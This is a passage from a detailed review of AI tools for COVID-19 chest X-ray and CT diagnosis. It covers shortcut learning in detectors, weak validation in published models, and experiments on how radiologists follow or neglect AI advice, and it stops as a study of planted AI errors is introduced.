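A tool that identifies COVID-19 would be more useful to an emergency doctor than one that highlights consolidation. To train such a tool, developers need X-rays of people with and without the disease. In 2020, many groups took the COVID-19 X-rays from one collection and the rest from another. Any consistent difference between the two collections then predicted the diagnosis perfectly, so software could score very highly by learning to tell the collections apart. Relying on such a clue instead of on signs of disease is called shortcut learning.

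DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) investigated how far this had happened in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*. They built their own detectors by following the methods in published papers. Alex DeGrave told Physics World (*Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*) that researchers usually publish instructions for making a model but not the trained model itself. The audit therefore tested a common method and not any particular group's software, which might have behaved somewhat differently.

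For patients with COVID-19, the team used 408 X-rays that other researchers had gathered from journal articles and websites. For patients without it, they used 112,120 X-rays from a single NIH hospital. The detectors did very well on further X-rays from the same two collections. On X-rays from hospitals around Valencia in Spain, they lost half of their predictive performance. (The Allen School (2021), the researchers' computer science school at the University of Washington, says that "accuracy" fell by half, but a detector that was almost always right would then be no better than a coin toss. The paper does not claim that.)

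DeGrave and colleagues checked other possible reasons for the drop. The Spanish X-rays may have been harder to classify, since journals tend to print striking examples of a disease. But the drop remained when the team counted a Spanish X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19 on it, and simpler networks did no better.

They then looked for the shortcuts. Radiographers mark an X-ray with a letter to show which side is left or right, and the style of these letters differed between the collections. Maps of the areas that most influenced the detectors often highlighted the letters, along with arrows, the edges of the image and the outline of the heart. To test whether these areas really mattered, the team edited some X-rays and ran them through the software again. The paper gives the changes in log odds, which convert to roughly the following:

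| Change to the X-ray | Effect on the software's odds of COVID-19 |
|---|---|
| Letter from a COVID-19 X-ray pasted onto one without the disease | Multiplied by about 1,000,000 |
| Letter from an X-ray without the disease pasted onto a COVID-19 one | Divided by about 280 |
| Shoulders moved to the top corners of an X-ray without the disease | Multiplied by about 700 |

Multiplying the odds by a million raises an estimated probability of 0.1% to 99.9%. These are individual examples, and the effect on other X-rays may be smaller. But the team compared each edit with 1,000 edits to random patches of the same size, which rarely or never had as large an effect.

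The detectors probably learned something about the disease as well. When the researchers trained another kind of network to make healthy X-rays look like COVID-19 ones, it made the lungs cloudier, as a radiologist would expect, but it changed the letters and borders too. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of the detectors' performance came from real signs of COVID-19. Half of the performance disappeared in Spain, and some of the rest could have come from shortcuts that work in more than one hospital. The researchers did not measure how much did.

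Collecting all the images in one region did not solve the problem. The team also trained detectors on the Spanish X-rays, where patients with and without the disease came from the same area, and these performed badly on the first collection. The Spanish images came from two archives, made at different times and by different sets of hospitals, so the detectors could still use differences between the archives as shortcuts. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* found two shortcuts, image sharpness and contrast, in COVIDx, a popular open collection assembled by computer scientists, but found neither in three collections curated by medical professionals.

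### Why published studies missed the problem

A detector that uses shortcuts appears to perform very well when its developers test it on images from the same source as its training images. Most developers tested their detectors this way. Roberts, Driggs and colleagues (2020), in *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate*, searched for every paper from January to early October 2020 that described a new machine-learning model for COVID-19 on chest X-rays or CT scans. They read 319 in full and found only 61 documented well enough to examine in detail. They judged none of the models fit for clinical use.

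Of those 61 papers, 47 tested their model only on data from the source used to train it. Another 13 reported an external test, but in one of these the "external" images included the training images. The developers had not noticed, because public collections often contain copies of one another. Anyone could contribute to some of these collections, so there was no way to confirm that a patient labelled as having COVID-19 had it.

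Several studies took their COVID-19 images from adults and their comparison images from children. Software could do well on such a set by distinguishing adults' chests from children's. In an emergency department that treats adults, the same software might label every patient positive.

Roberts and colleagues judged the evidence for these models, and a poorly documented model may still give good advice. But a hospital could not have known which models did. Developers of the most popular types of network for X-rays reported accuracies between 88% and 99%, but no one could tell from those figures whether a model was detecting disease or recognizing which hospital an X-ray came from.

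A second review, *Prediction models for diagnosis and prognosis of covid-19* (Wynants, Van Calster and colleagues, 2020), was updated several times during the pandemic. The final version, published in 2022, covers 731 models or tests of models, and the team rated 545 of them at high risk of bias. That figure is easy to misquote because it includes no diagnostic models. All 545 predict who will catch COVID-19 or how ill patients will become. The team had stopped appraising diagnostic models because laboratory tests became widely available after the summer of 2020.

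Wynants and colleagues last assessed imaging models in their previous update, which covers papers published up to 1 July 2020. They rated all 232 models, including 75 based on medical images, at high or unclear risk of bias. Among the imaging models, 73% came from studies that had collected their data in an unsuitable or unclear way. For about half, it was unclear whether doctors had suspected COVID-19 in the comparison patients. A doctor would want the advice only for patients suspected of having the disease.

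Only one imaging model had a calibration plot, which compares the predicted probabilities with how often patients had the disease. Without this comparison, a doctor who sees a 90% probability of COVID-19 can't assume that nine in ten patients with that score are infected.

Software that performs worse in new hospitals can still help doctors detect COVID-19. AlNuaimi and AlKetbi describe a study by Dorr and colleagues in which 54 radiologists read chest X-rays with and without AI. The software's area under the curve was 0.96 on the developers' own validation images and 0.83 on images from elsewhere. With its help, the readers' sensitivity rose from 47% to 61%, while their specificity fell from 79% to 75%. Among 1,000 patients of whom 100 had COVID-19, that would mean 14 more infections found and 36 more false alarms. Whether this is a good exchange depends on what happens to the 36 additional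 patients wrongly identified as infected. The averages do not show how often the readers followed wrong advice.

### Why a doctor cannot spot a shortcut

Hospitals rely on doctors to catch the software's mistakes, but doctors need some reason to doubt its advice. When the software uses a shortcut, such as a letter in the corner of the image, the screen shows a confident result without indicating that the letter influenced it, so the shortcut gives the doctor no reason for doubt. DeGrave told the Allen School that a physician would expect a finding of COVID-19 to be based on patterns in the X-ray that reflect the disease.

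Looking at the X-ray again may not help a doctor identify a false COVID-19 result. In Nottingham, readers could examine a falsely marked spot on a mammogram and sometimes recognise normal tissue. A doctor who sees clear lungs cannot dismiss a COVID-19 result so easily, because many infected people have clear X-rays. The software might also have detected something too subtle for the doctor to see, as the San Diego software apparently did. A doctor could therefore reasonably trust the software even when it is wrong.

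Experience with the tool is also a poor basis for judging it. A shortcut can work well in the hospital where the software was developed, so doctors there may have good reason to trust the software and recommend it to others. A doctor sees only a handful of X-rays on a shift, and Joseph Janizek, DeGrave's co-author, told the Allen School that a system might seem to behave well on a handful and that the problems become clear only over many.

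If the letters on a new hospital's X-rays happened to resemble those in the COVID-19 collection, the software might flag almost everyone, and staff would notice within a day. Shortcuts that often give the right answer are harder to detect. Staff often use a portable machine for patients too ill to stand, which changes the direction of the X-ray beam. DeGrave and colleagues found that a network can recognise that direction even in images from new hospitals. During an outbreak, very ill patients are more likely than others to have COVID-19 pneumonia, so software that responded only to the beam's direction would often be correct.

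It might seem not to matter why advice is right as long as it is right. The trouble is that the doctor already knows how ill the patient is. Carlile and colleagues describe emergency doctors as starting with an estimate of how likely a disease is and revising it after seeing the X-ray. Suppose, as an invented example, that a doctor puts the chance of COVID-19 at 20% because the patient is severely breathless. The software flags the X-ray, and the doctor knows that it flags patients with COVID-19 four times as often as patients without it. Bayes' rule gives

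new odds = old odds × 4 = 0.25 × 4 = 1,

which is a chance of 50%. But if the software reacted only to the portable machine, and the staff used that machine because the patient was breathless, the flag adds nothing and the chance is still 20%. The doctor has counted the breathlessness twice. The calculation was correct, so this would be over-reliance without any automation bias.

The same shortcut also makes the software miss infected patients who seem well. They walk to the X-ray room and have an ordinary view taken, so the software does not flag COVID-19. Good advice would be most valuable for these patients, because the doctor has no other reason to suspect the disease.

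The San Diego tool was easier to check because it coloured a particular area as probable consolidation instead of identifying the virus, and a doctor could look at that area and disagree. DeGrave and colleagues similarly recommend training software to measure how much disease is visible rather than to identify the virus. This does not remove the danger altogether, since they also cite an earlier study in which pneumonia detectors had learned from text printed on the X-rays.

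Most safeguards therefore have to be in place before the advice reaches a doctor. DeGrave and Janizek told Physics World that developers should collect images of patients with and without the disease from every participating hospital, ask clinicians which misleading clues to look for, and audit the software before using it elsewhere. They added that these steps would not be enough on their own. Testing on another hospital's images is necessary, but it cannot reveal a shortcut that works at both hospitals.

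### After the first wave

The flawed detectors probably harmed few patients. DeGrave told the Allen School in 2021 that clinical use was "rare or nonexistent", because doctors usually diagnosed COVID-19 with PCR and hospitals feared liability. He had no complete record of where the models had been distributed. At least one of them, COVID-Net, had reached several hospitals, but it was unclear whether doctors used it for patients or only for research.

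Chest X-rays were also becoming less important in diagnosing COVID-19. The European Society of Radiology and the European Society of Thoracic Imaging had strongly advised against using them as a first-line test, according to *Automatic coronavirus disease 2019 diagnosis based on chest radiography and deep learning*. Once laboratory results came quickly, doctors had much less need for software that predicted them from X-rays.

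AlNuaimi and AlKetbi concluded in 2022 that most studies had found AI at least as good as experienced chest radiologists at detecting COVID-19 on X-rays. *Artificial Intelligence in Infectious Disease Diagnostic Technologies*, a 2025 review, still cites areas under the curve of up to 0.95, and sensitivity and specificity above 90%, for AI in COVID-19 imaging.

In *Artificial Intelligence Applied to Chest X-ray*, Ippolito, Maino and colleagues (2023) tried to avoid the shortcuts found in earlier work. They built software that outlines the affected areas of lung as well as giving a diagnosis. All 2,640 X-rays came from the emergency department of one hospital in Monza, Italy, which took them with a portable machine on fixed settings. That removes differences between hospitals and machines. But the COVID-19 X-rays dated from April to October 2020, and the others from no later than September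 2018. Anything else that changed in the department between those dates, such as how staff positioned patients or processed the images, would still distinguish the two groups.

In a study by Ippolito and colleagues, the software had a sensitivity of 94.7% for COVID-19 and a specificity of 80.2%, almost the same as an experienced radiologist's. These figures are hard to rely on because the study reports 1,419 correctly identified COVID-19 X-rays in a set that contained only 1,140. The radiologists read the X-rays without seeing the software's output, so the study did not test whether they would have followed its advice.

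## Radiologists reading COVID-19 CT scans with AI

CT studies give better evidence of how radiologists rely on AI than most of the X-ray research, because several teams measured radiologists' conclusions both with and without AI advice. CT images the lungs in thin slices, which avoids the overlapping shadows of an X-ray. But COVID-19 still looks much like other pneumonias on CT, so radiologists had good reason to want a second opinion.

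### How CO-RADS grades a scan

Prokop, van Everdingen and colleagues (2020), in *CO-RADS*, proposed the five-step scale for reporting these scans. *Radiological Findings Increased the Successful of COVID-19 Diagnosis in Hospitalized Patients* explains what each category means. In category 1, the lungs look normal or have a problem other than infection. Category 2 is typical of a different infection. Category 3 is equivocal because the abnormalities fit both COVID-19 and other diseases. Category 4 means high suspicion of COVID-19. Category 5 requires hazy patches, called ground-glass opacities, in several places near the surface of both lungs.

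The scale grades the image and cannot establish whether the patient is infected. Between 20% and 40% of patients with a category 3 scan have COVID-19, according to Rizzetto, Berta and colleagues (2022) in *Diagnostic Performance in Differentiating COVID-19 from Other Viral Pneumonias on CT Imaging*. Even a normal scan does not rule out infection. *The role of chest imaging in the diagnosis, management, and monitoring* reports that roughly 5–15% of patients with symptomatic, confirmed COVID-19 have no sign of pneumonia on CT. In some studies, infection was more common in category 1 than in category 2, probably because category 2 scans show another explanation for the patient's symptoms.

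### Six radiologists and a more accurate model

Bai, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *AI Augmentation of Radiologist Performance in Distinguishing COVID-19 from Pneumonia*, trained a neural network to tell COVID-19 from other pneumonias. Six radiologists, each with at least ten years' experience of chest CT, classified 119 scans without its help. At least a day later, they read the same scans in a different order with the network's estimated probability of COVID-19.

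| | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists alone | 85% | 79% | 88% |
| Radiologists with AI | 90% | 88% | 91% |
| Model alone, same scans | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| Model alone, scans from other hospitals | 87% | 89% | 86% |

Bai and colleagues acknowledge that some of the radiologists' improvement may have come from seeing the scans twice. Diagnosing COVID-19 more readily would not explain the improvement, because that would have raised sensitivity but lowered specificity, and both rose.

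The radiologists improved with the model's help, but they would have made fewer mistakes by copying its answers. On 119 scans, the model made about five mistakes, while the average radiologist made about 18 alone and 12 with its help. Since the model made only about five mistakes, at least seven of those 12 were on scans it had classified correctly.

This suggests under-reliance. If radiologists changed an answer only when the model disagreed with it, their under-reliance rate was between 39% and 67%. The range is wide because Bai and colleagues report only totals, which do not show how often the model and the radiologists made the same mistakes.

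The radiologists received no feedback after the first session, so they could not compare their own accuracy with the model's. A radiologist with 20 years' experience who disagrees with new software has no obvious reason to assume the software is right.

### Why copying the model could fail in another hospital

The model's 96% accuracy was measured on patients from the same hospitals that supplied its training scans. At other hospitals, its accuracy fell to 87%. If radiologists there were right 85% of the time without the model, as in the experiment, copying its answers would improve their accuracy by two percentage points instead of 11. The two-point gain is a guess because nobody tested radiologists on those scans.

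The 87% may itself be too high. Most of the COVID-19 patients were in China and most of the others were in the United States, so the model could have learned to recognise differences between countries or scanners, the kind of shortcut that X-ray detectors had learned. The test at other hospitals did not remove this problem, because its COVID-19 scans came from Yongzhou in China and its other scans from Pennsylvania. Bai and colleagues accept that such differences might have influenced the model or the radiologists. The radiologists also knew each patient's age, which was a clue because the COVID-19 patients averaged 48 years and the others 62.

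AI can perform much worse on patients with a condition missing from its training data. *Radiation-Induced Pneumonitis in the Era of the COVID-19 Pandemic* tested different software, trained on patients in Wuhan, on Italian patients with lung cancer. Some had lungs inflamed by radiotherapy, which can resemble COVID-19 on CT. The software labelled almost all of them as suspected COVID-19 cases, giving a specificity of 2%. Counting only those with an estimated risk above 30% as suspected cases raised specificity to 63%. A radiologist who knew about the radiotherapy could have dismissed many of these warnings, but one in the habit of copying the software would have had to stop doing so.

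The International Consortium for COVID-19 Imaging AI (ICOVAI), a group of European hospitals and companies, built software that outlined the affected parts of the lungs and suggested a CO-RADS category. In *Is the generalizability of a developed artificial intelligence algorithm for COVID-19*, Topff, Groot Lipman and colleagues (2023) report how it performed on scans held back from its development data and on 374 scans from five other hospitals.

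They measured agreement on the CO-RADS category with a statistic called weighted kappa:

kappa = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance).

A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. In the version used here, a disagreement of two categories counts twice as much as a disagreement of one. The Dice coefficient measures how closely the outlines match. It is twice the volume that both the software and the radiologists marked, divided by the sum of the volumes each marked, and it equals 1 when the outlines match exactly.

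| | Internal test | Other hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement on CO-RADS category (kappa) | 0.78 | 0.62 |
| Exactly the same category | 71% | 62% |
| Overlap of affected areas (Dice) | 0.76 | 0.59 |
| Overlap of whole-lung outlines (Dice) | 0.97 | 0.97 |

Many disagreements were small, but some would have mattered. Radiologists at the other hospitals put 108 scans in category 5, and the software put ten of those in category 1 or 2. One of the ten, which the software rated negative, came from a 55-year-old with small patches typical of COVID-19, and a PCR test later confirmed the disease. A radiologist could easily miss small patches after seeing that rating, much as mammogram readers missed cancers that software had left unmarked. In the opposite direction, the software chose category 5 for a 70-year-old intensive care patient whose pneumonia did not look like COVID-19.

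The internal test was probably too easy, which would explain part of the fall. Before dividing up their data, the developers removed 409 scans, almost a third of the total, because no two radiologists had agreed on the category. In the test at other hospitals, a third radiologist settled disagreements and the difficult scans stayed in. Agreement between pairs of radiologists on the development scans, including many of those later removed, had a kappa of 0.72, so the software's 0.62 at the other hospitals was lower, but not drastically.

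Topff and colleagues concluded that the software's limited reproducibility restricted its potential for clinical use. They tested the software without radiologists, so they could not tell how many of its mistakes a radiologist would have caught.

### Showing advice only when the radiologist is unsure

If radiologists cannot know in advance when to trust the software, a hospital might show its output only on scans where they need help. *Optimising strategies for artificial intelligence-assisted classification of viral pneumonias on CT imaging* (Rizzetto, 2025) tested this idea at the Niguarda hospital in Milan. Three radiologists assigned CO-RADS categories to 220 scans, 151 showing COVID-19 and 69 showing other viral pneumonias. They then saw the AI's result and could change their answer. The study compared showing the AI's advice on every scan (default display) with showing it only on scans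 the radiologist had first put in category 3 (selective display).

| | Accuracy | Equivocal readings |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 78% | 15% |
| AI on every scan | 81% | 16% |
| AI on equivocal scans only | 79% | 10% |

Rizzetto recommends selective display, although default display had higher accuracy, because of the results on scans that radiologists had first found equivocal. With selective display, they reached a decision on about a third of these scans, and around 85% of those decisions were correct.

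Advice helped much less when radiologists had been confident in their reading. They changed 7% of those readings, correcting a wrong diagnosis in 45% of the changes and abandoning a correct one in 55%. That is about six helpful and seven harmful changes per radiologist, which is only weak evidence that the advice did net harm on these scans, but there is no sign that it helped overall.

The near-even split is consistent with the AI being about as accurate as the radiologists. When two equally accurate readers choose between the same two diagnoses, each is right in half of their disagreements. Radiologists who defer to such an AI when it disagrees with them therefore do not become more accurate on average, unless they can tell when it is right.

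The earlier study by Rizzetto and colleagues suggests that the AI was no better overall than radiologists. They tested a classifier from the same hospital on a set with the same numbers of COVID-19 and other scans. The classifier calculated numerical features of each scan, and a small neural network used them to estimate the probability of COVID-19. It was right on 79% of the scans, while four readers averaged 78% if category 3 counted as COVID-19 and about 75% if it did not. So ignoring the AI in Milan was not obviously a mistake, whereas it was for the radiologists in Bai's experiment.

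The classifier did better than the readers on difficult scans. Of the 220 scans, 43 got a category 3 rating from at least two readers. On these, the classifier was right 74% of the time and the readers 45–55%, depending on how equivocal answers were counted. With so few scans, its lead over most individual readers could be due to chance. The COVID-19 scans were also from 2020 and 2021 and the others from 2015 to 2019, so the classifier might have told them apart partly by a change in how the hospital took scans. Still, if the advantage is real, it explains why advice would be most useful on equivocal scans.

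This leaves the question of why default display had the higher accuracy, if the extra changes lost more correct answers than wrong ones. The published figures fit together if radiologists moved those confident readings to category 3 and if accuracy covers only the readings outside that category. Under these assumptions, 1,000 readings would divide up roughly as follows:

| | Right | Wrong | Equivocal | Accuracy of definite readings |
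|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 663 | 187 | 150 | 78% |
| AI on every scan | 673 | 167 | 160 | 80% |
| AI on equivocal scans only | 706 | 194 | 100 | 78% |

The figures in the last column are within about a percentage point of the published accuracies, and rounding could explain the difference. If this reconstruction is right, default display made the radiologists look more accurate mainly by making them less willing to commit to an answer. They gave 27 fewer wrong answers than with selective display, but also 33 fewer right ones.

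The better display would then depend on what the hospital does with patients whose scans are read as equivocal. If they can wait in a single room for a PCR result, an equivocal reading is safer than a confident wrong one. In a crowded emergency department, 60 more equivocal readings per 1,000 patients could be a serious burden.

The accuracy figures may instead count category 3 as COVID-19, as one analysis in the earlier study did. Default display would then have produced about 20 more correct results per 1,000 than selective display, and following the recommendation would lower accuracy. But that difference of two percentage points is only four or five scans per radiologist. Selective display did produce a statistically significant fall in equivocal readings, so the study supports the recommendation as a way to reduce uncertainty, but not as a way to reduce mistakes.

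Selective display also offers no help to a radiologist who is confident and wrong, and this weakness would matter more with better software. The AI in Milan was too inaccurate for it to matter much, but if a model really were right 96% of the time, a hospital would be hiding good advice on those scans. The safety net in the German breast screening study did contradict radiologists' decisions, but only when the software rated the exam as highly suspicious.

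### When following the advice corrects a human bias

Doctors also used CT to judge the severity of COVID-19 pneumonia by estimating the percentage of the lungs affected. Bercean, Birhala and colleagues (2023), in *Evidence of a cognitive bias in the quantification of COVID-19 with CT*, found that radiologists tend to overestimate this percentage.

The researchers attribute the error to how people compare sizes. People focus on one dimension, such as width, and do not allow enough for the others. A circle 80% as wide as another has only 64% of its area, and a sphere 80% as wide has only 51% of the volume, but both look closer to 80%. To test this explanation, the researchers showed 40 radiologists artificial lung images with the affected area already coloured in, so the radiologists did not have to find the disease themselves. They still overestimated the affected area by about ten percentage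 points on images designed to produce the illusion. More senior radiologists overestimated less, but did not avoid the error.

The team then ran a randomised trial at a county hospital in Timișoara, Romania, in February and March 2022. Radiologists there already used Rayscape, a commercial tool that colours the affected areas and gives a percentage. For each patient, a computer randomly selected whether to show Rayscape's output or a notice that it was unavailable. The researchers randomised 85 patients and excluded nine whose radiology reports gave no percentage, which left 38 in each arm. Two radiologists who were not otherwise involved marked the affected areas by hand to provide the correct answer.

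Radiologists overestimated lung involvement in their reports by an average of 9.5 percentage points without the AI and 1.0 with it. Bercean and colleagues note that average involvement differs by 15–25 points between adjacent levels of clinical severity, so an error of nearly ten points could make a borderline patient look more seriously ill. The software's own estimates were typically within a few points of the correct answer, so radiologists who kept their own estimates instead of accepting the AI's would usually have been less accurate.

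The size of the effect is less certain than the averages suggest. At least one author is affiliated with Rayscape, which makes the tool. The radiologists did not know what the trial was measuring, but they knew whether they had the AI for each patient, and they might have estimated more roughly without the tool they were used to. The paper also reports a p-value below 0.001, but if the uncertainty given for each average is a 95% confidence interval, as labeled, the p-value should be about 0.04.

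Not every radiologist used the tool, and the trial did not record who did. Bercean and colleagues say that it was most popular with younger radiologists, who were also the most prone to overestimate. If the software's average error was close to zero, the estimates reported in the AI arm had moved about 90% of the way towards the software's. That is a large shift given that some radiologists ignored the tool. They may have been the ones who needed it least, or chance may have exaggerated the benefit in such a small trial.

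The team also examined older reports from the same hospital, written between August 2021 and January 2022, when it apparently already had the software. The average overestimate was 7.3 points, much closer to the trial's result without AI than with it. At a second provider, without the software, the overestimate was 18.6 points. The tool may therefore help in everyday use, but probably less than the trial implies.

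The averages also hide individual errors, because an overestimate for one patient cancels an underestimate for another. Bercean and colleagues warn that radiologists could replace their own bias with automation bias, but they did not separately analyse the patients for whom the software's percentage was wrong. A radiologist who has learned that the software's percentage is usually better than their own may copy it even when it is wrong.

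## Following wrong advice and ignoring right advice on chest X-rays

Researchers do not seem to have deliberately given doctors wrong AI advice on COVID-19 images and measured which doctors followed it. Bai's and Rizzetto's CT experiments used the software's real output, and other studies asked doctors for their opinions. In *Evaluating Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) techniques in chest radiology imaging*, for example, 26 medical experts judged visual explanations of AI diagnoses on pneumonia X-rays and COVID-19 CT scans. They were mostly neutral on whether the explanations had increased their trust in AI. The closest evidence on following wrong advice comes from studies of chest X-rays for other conditions.

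One COVID-19 study did deliberately include wrong advice, but it used clinical data instead of images. Wysocki, Davies and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals*, gave 23 healthcare professionals ten invented patients who had both cancer and COVID-19. A tool called CORONET recommended admitting or discharging each patient. It assesses only the severity of COVID-19, so it wrongly recommended discharging two patients, "Daniel" and "Christine", who needed admission for reasons related to their chemotherapy. Fifteen participants discharged Daniel and 11 discharged Christine. When the tool was right, participants made the correct decision almost nine times in ten. Nobody judged the patients without the tool, so some participants might have missed the complications anyway.

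### The same advice from an AI or a colleague

In *Do as AI say* (2021), Gaube, Suresh and colleagues tested 138 radiologists and 127 doctors in internal or emergency medicine, who often look at chest X-rays but have less training in reading them. Every doctor reviewed the same eight patient cases, each with an X-ray, a short history and advice that listed findings and gave a diagnosis. The advice was accurate for six cases and inaccurate for two, chosen at random for each doctor.

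Human experts wrote all the advice. The researchers told some doctors that it came from "CHEST-AI", a deep-learning model, and others that it came from "Dr. S. Johnson", an experienced radiologist. They said that both performed as well as experts in the field.

| | Radiologists | Internal and emergency doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Followed both pieces of inaccurate advice | 27.54% | 41.73% |
| Followed one and rejected the other | 44.20% | 40.95% |
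| Rejected both | 28.26% | 17.32% |

These shares mean that radiologists followed about 50% of the inaccurate advice and the other doctors about 62%. The paper also reports that radiologists did 40.1% better with accurate advice than with inaccurate advice, and the other doctors 37.5% better. If these are percentage points, the only reading that fits the doctors' individual scores, radiologists rejected about 10% of the accurate advice and the other doctors about 25%. The less specialised doctors followed more of the wrong advice and also rejected more of the right advice, so greater trust in the advice can't by itself explain the difference.

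Difficult images cannot explain the gap, as they might in Cologne, because different doctors received inaccurate advice on different patients. But here too, no doctors read the images without advice. Gaube and colleagues also counted any disagreement with inaccurate advice as a correct diagnosis, although some of the doctors' alternative diagnoses were probably wrong.

The label changed what radiologists said about the advice but not what they did with it. They rated its quality about half a point lower on a seven-point scale when they thought it came from an AI. The other doctors' ratings did not differ significantly. In both groups, the label had no significant effect on accuracy. Doctors were as easily misled by Dr. Johnson as by CHEST-AI, so anchoring describes the result better than automation bias does. It also means that a hospital can't judge how much its radiologists rely on an AI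 by asking what they think of it. (Later experiments, including *Fool Me Once?* (2024) and the one in RSNA's *AI influences diagnostic decisions*, varied the explanation that came with the advice.)

Gaube and colleagues call doctors who followed both pieces of inaccurate advice "susceptible" and those who rejected both "critical", but two cases per doctor are too few to support these labels. If every radiologist had the same 50% chance of following each piece, a quarter would follow both and a quarter would reject both by luck. If the other doctors all had a 62% chance, about 39% would follow both and 14% would reject both. These percentages are close to the actual results. This may be why no characteristic the researchers measured, such as years of practice or attitude to AI, predicted who was susceptible.

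Rejecting both pieces of wrong advice did not necessarily show good judgement. Of the 39 radiologists who did so, 21 also rejected at least one accurate diagnosis, as did 17 of the 22 other doctors who rejected both.

The effect of the advice also varied by patient. Doctors did fairly well on one case whatever advice they received, but their accuracy on two others depended heavily on the advice. Those two cases involved areas that readers often fail to check, behind the heart and at the top of the lungs. The experiment took 10 to 15 minutes online, and the doctors were mostly young, so experienced radiologists at work might do better.

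### A more accurate AI that brought no average gain

The doctors in Gaube's study saw advice that was either right or wrong. Real software often gives a probability, and doctors have to decide how much to adjust their own estimate. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) studied this in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, using 227 radiologists and real predictions from CheXpert, an academic model for chest X-rays. The paper is an economics working paper, revised in November 2025, and has not been peer-reviewed by a journal.

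The radiologists read X-rays of past patients from Stanford. They used a slider to give the probability of each condition, and said whether it needed treatment or follow-up. The experiment varied whether they saw the X-ray alone, with the AI's predictions, with the patient's clinical history, or with both.

Most of the radiologists (159) read each patient's X-ray only once. Another 33 read the X-rays of the same 60 patients in all four conditions, with readings of the same patient at least two weeks apart. The remaining 35 read the X-rays of 50 patients without AI and then with it. The experiment therefore shows how the 68 radiologists in the last two groups changed their estimates for particular patients.

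Many chest conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers asked five experienced chest radiologists to assess every patient. A condition counted as present if the average of their probability estimates was above 50%. The main results cover two broad findings: cloudy areas in the lungs, and abnormalities of the heart or the centre of the chest.

CheXpert was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, with an area under the curve of 0.85. When radiologists saw its predictions, their estimates moved 18% closer to the AI's but, on average, no closer to the experts' answer. The clinical history, which CheXpert did not use, reduced their average error by 4%.

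The average combines gains and losses. Predictions helped when the AI gave a condition a probability near zero, and did harm when it gave an intermediate probability. They also helped radiologists who had been unsure, but hindered those who had been confident that the patient did not have the condition.

This is odd, because a rational person can ignore a useless prediction, so extra information should not make their decisions worse on average. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that radiologists made two mistakes when combining the predictions with their own judgement.

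### Too little weight, and the same evidence twice

The researchers describe a radiologist's estimate with this formula:

log(final odds) = *b* × log(strength of the AI's evidence) + *d* × log(odds without AI).

The strength of the AI's evidence is the number of times more likely its prediction would be if the patient had the condition than if they did not. A perfect reasoner would have *b* and *d* both equal to 1, and would judge the strength of the prediction in light of what they had already seen. In the model that fitted best, *b* was 0.26 and *d* was 0.87. Radiologists gave the AI's evidence about a quarter of its proper weight, an error that Agarwal and colleagues call automation neglect. (They use "automation bias" only for the opposite error, giving the AI more weight than one's own information.)

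The harm comes from radiologists treating the AI's prediction as independent of what they had seen, although both came from the same X-ray. Their other error, giving the prediction too little weight, can't explain the harm alone. A radiologist who adjusts in the right direction but not far enough will sometimes fail to change a wrong decision, but will not abandon a right one without good reason.

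Suppose that 100 of 1,000 patients have pneumonia, and that a faint shadow appears on the X-rays of 60 of these patients and 90 of the other 900. A radiologist who sees the shadow should estimate a 40% chance of pneumonia (60 in 150). The AI detects the same shadow and shows 40% whenever it is present. This gives the radiologist no new information, so the estimate should stay at 40%.

A radiologist who takes the prediction as separate evidence will calculate differently. The AI shows 40% for 60% of patients with pneumonia and 10% of patients without it, so the prediction looks like evidence with a strength of 6. Bayes' rule then gives

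new odds = old odds × 6 = (60 ÷ 90) × 6 = 4,

which is a chance of 80%. The shadow has been counted twice.

Underweighting the AI's advice makes the error smaller. A *b* of 0.26 reduces the multiplier from 6 to about 1.6. If the radiologist gives their own evidence full weight, the estimate then rises to 52% instead of 80%. This is still too far towards pneumonia, even though the radiologist has given the AI too little weight.

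Double counting can move an estimate in the wrong direction. Suppose the radiologist sees a denser shadow and puts the chance of pneumonia at 70%, but the AI shows 30% for the same X-ray. That should usually make the radiologist less confident. But 30% is well above the 10% rate of pneumonia among all patients, so a radiologist who treats the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading will become more confident. Similarly, in the experiment, when the AI's prediction was between 20% and 60%, radiologists gave higher probabilities with AI than without it, although the researchers calculated that they should have given lower ones.

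Agarwal and colleagues divided the readings according to what double counting should do, then checked what the AI's predictions had done:

| Expected effect of AI on a radiologist who double counts | Share of readings | Change in average error with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Better estimate | 24.7% | 11.1 points lower |
| Could go either way | 53.8% | 3.3 points higher |
| Worse estimate | 21.5% | 4.3 points higher |

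Weighted by their share of the readings, the gains lower the average error by 2.7 percentage points and the losses raise it by 2.7, so they cancel out.

The evidence for underweighting is stronger than the evidence for double counting. In all three models that the researchers compared, the AI's evidence had no more than half of its proper weight. The case for double counting depends on which model fitted best, a comparison the researchers had not preregistered. But only the model with double counting reproduced the harm from uncertain predictions, and the table also supports double counting.

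Agarwal and colleagues calculate that most cases are best left either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who does not see the AI's prediction. The AI alone was more accurate than radiologists using its predictions in the cases where those predictions helped them most clearly, and radiologists did better without the predictions when the AI was unsure. If missing a condition were harmful enough, radiologists would read about half of the cases, mostly without the AI's predictions.

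That recommendation assumes that radiologists would keep making the same errors. If they combined the two sources correctly, many more patients would benefit from having both. The researchers had already shown the radiologists 50 example X-rays with the AI's output and a summary of its accuracy, so a short introduction is apparently not enough to prevent these errors. Longer training or more experience might prevent them, but the experiment did not test either.

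### Keeping the result on file, or drawing a box

Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, planted errors in the AI results and recorded what the same radiologists decided without AI. Six radiologists read 90 chest X-rays, half of which showed lung cancer, and said whether each patient needed a follow-up CT scan. They read the whole set four times, in sessions at least a month apart.

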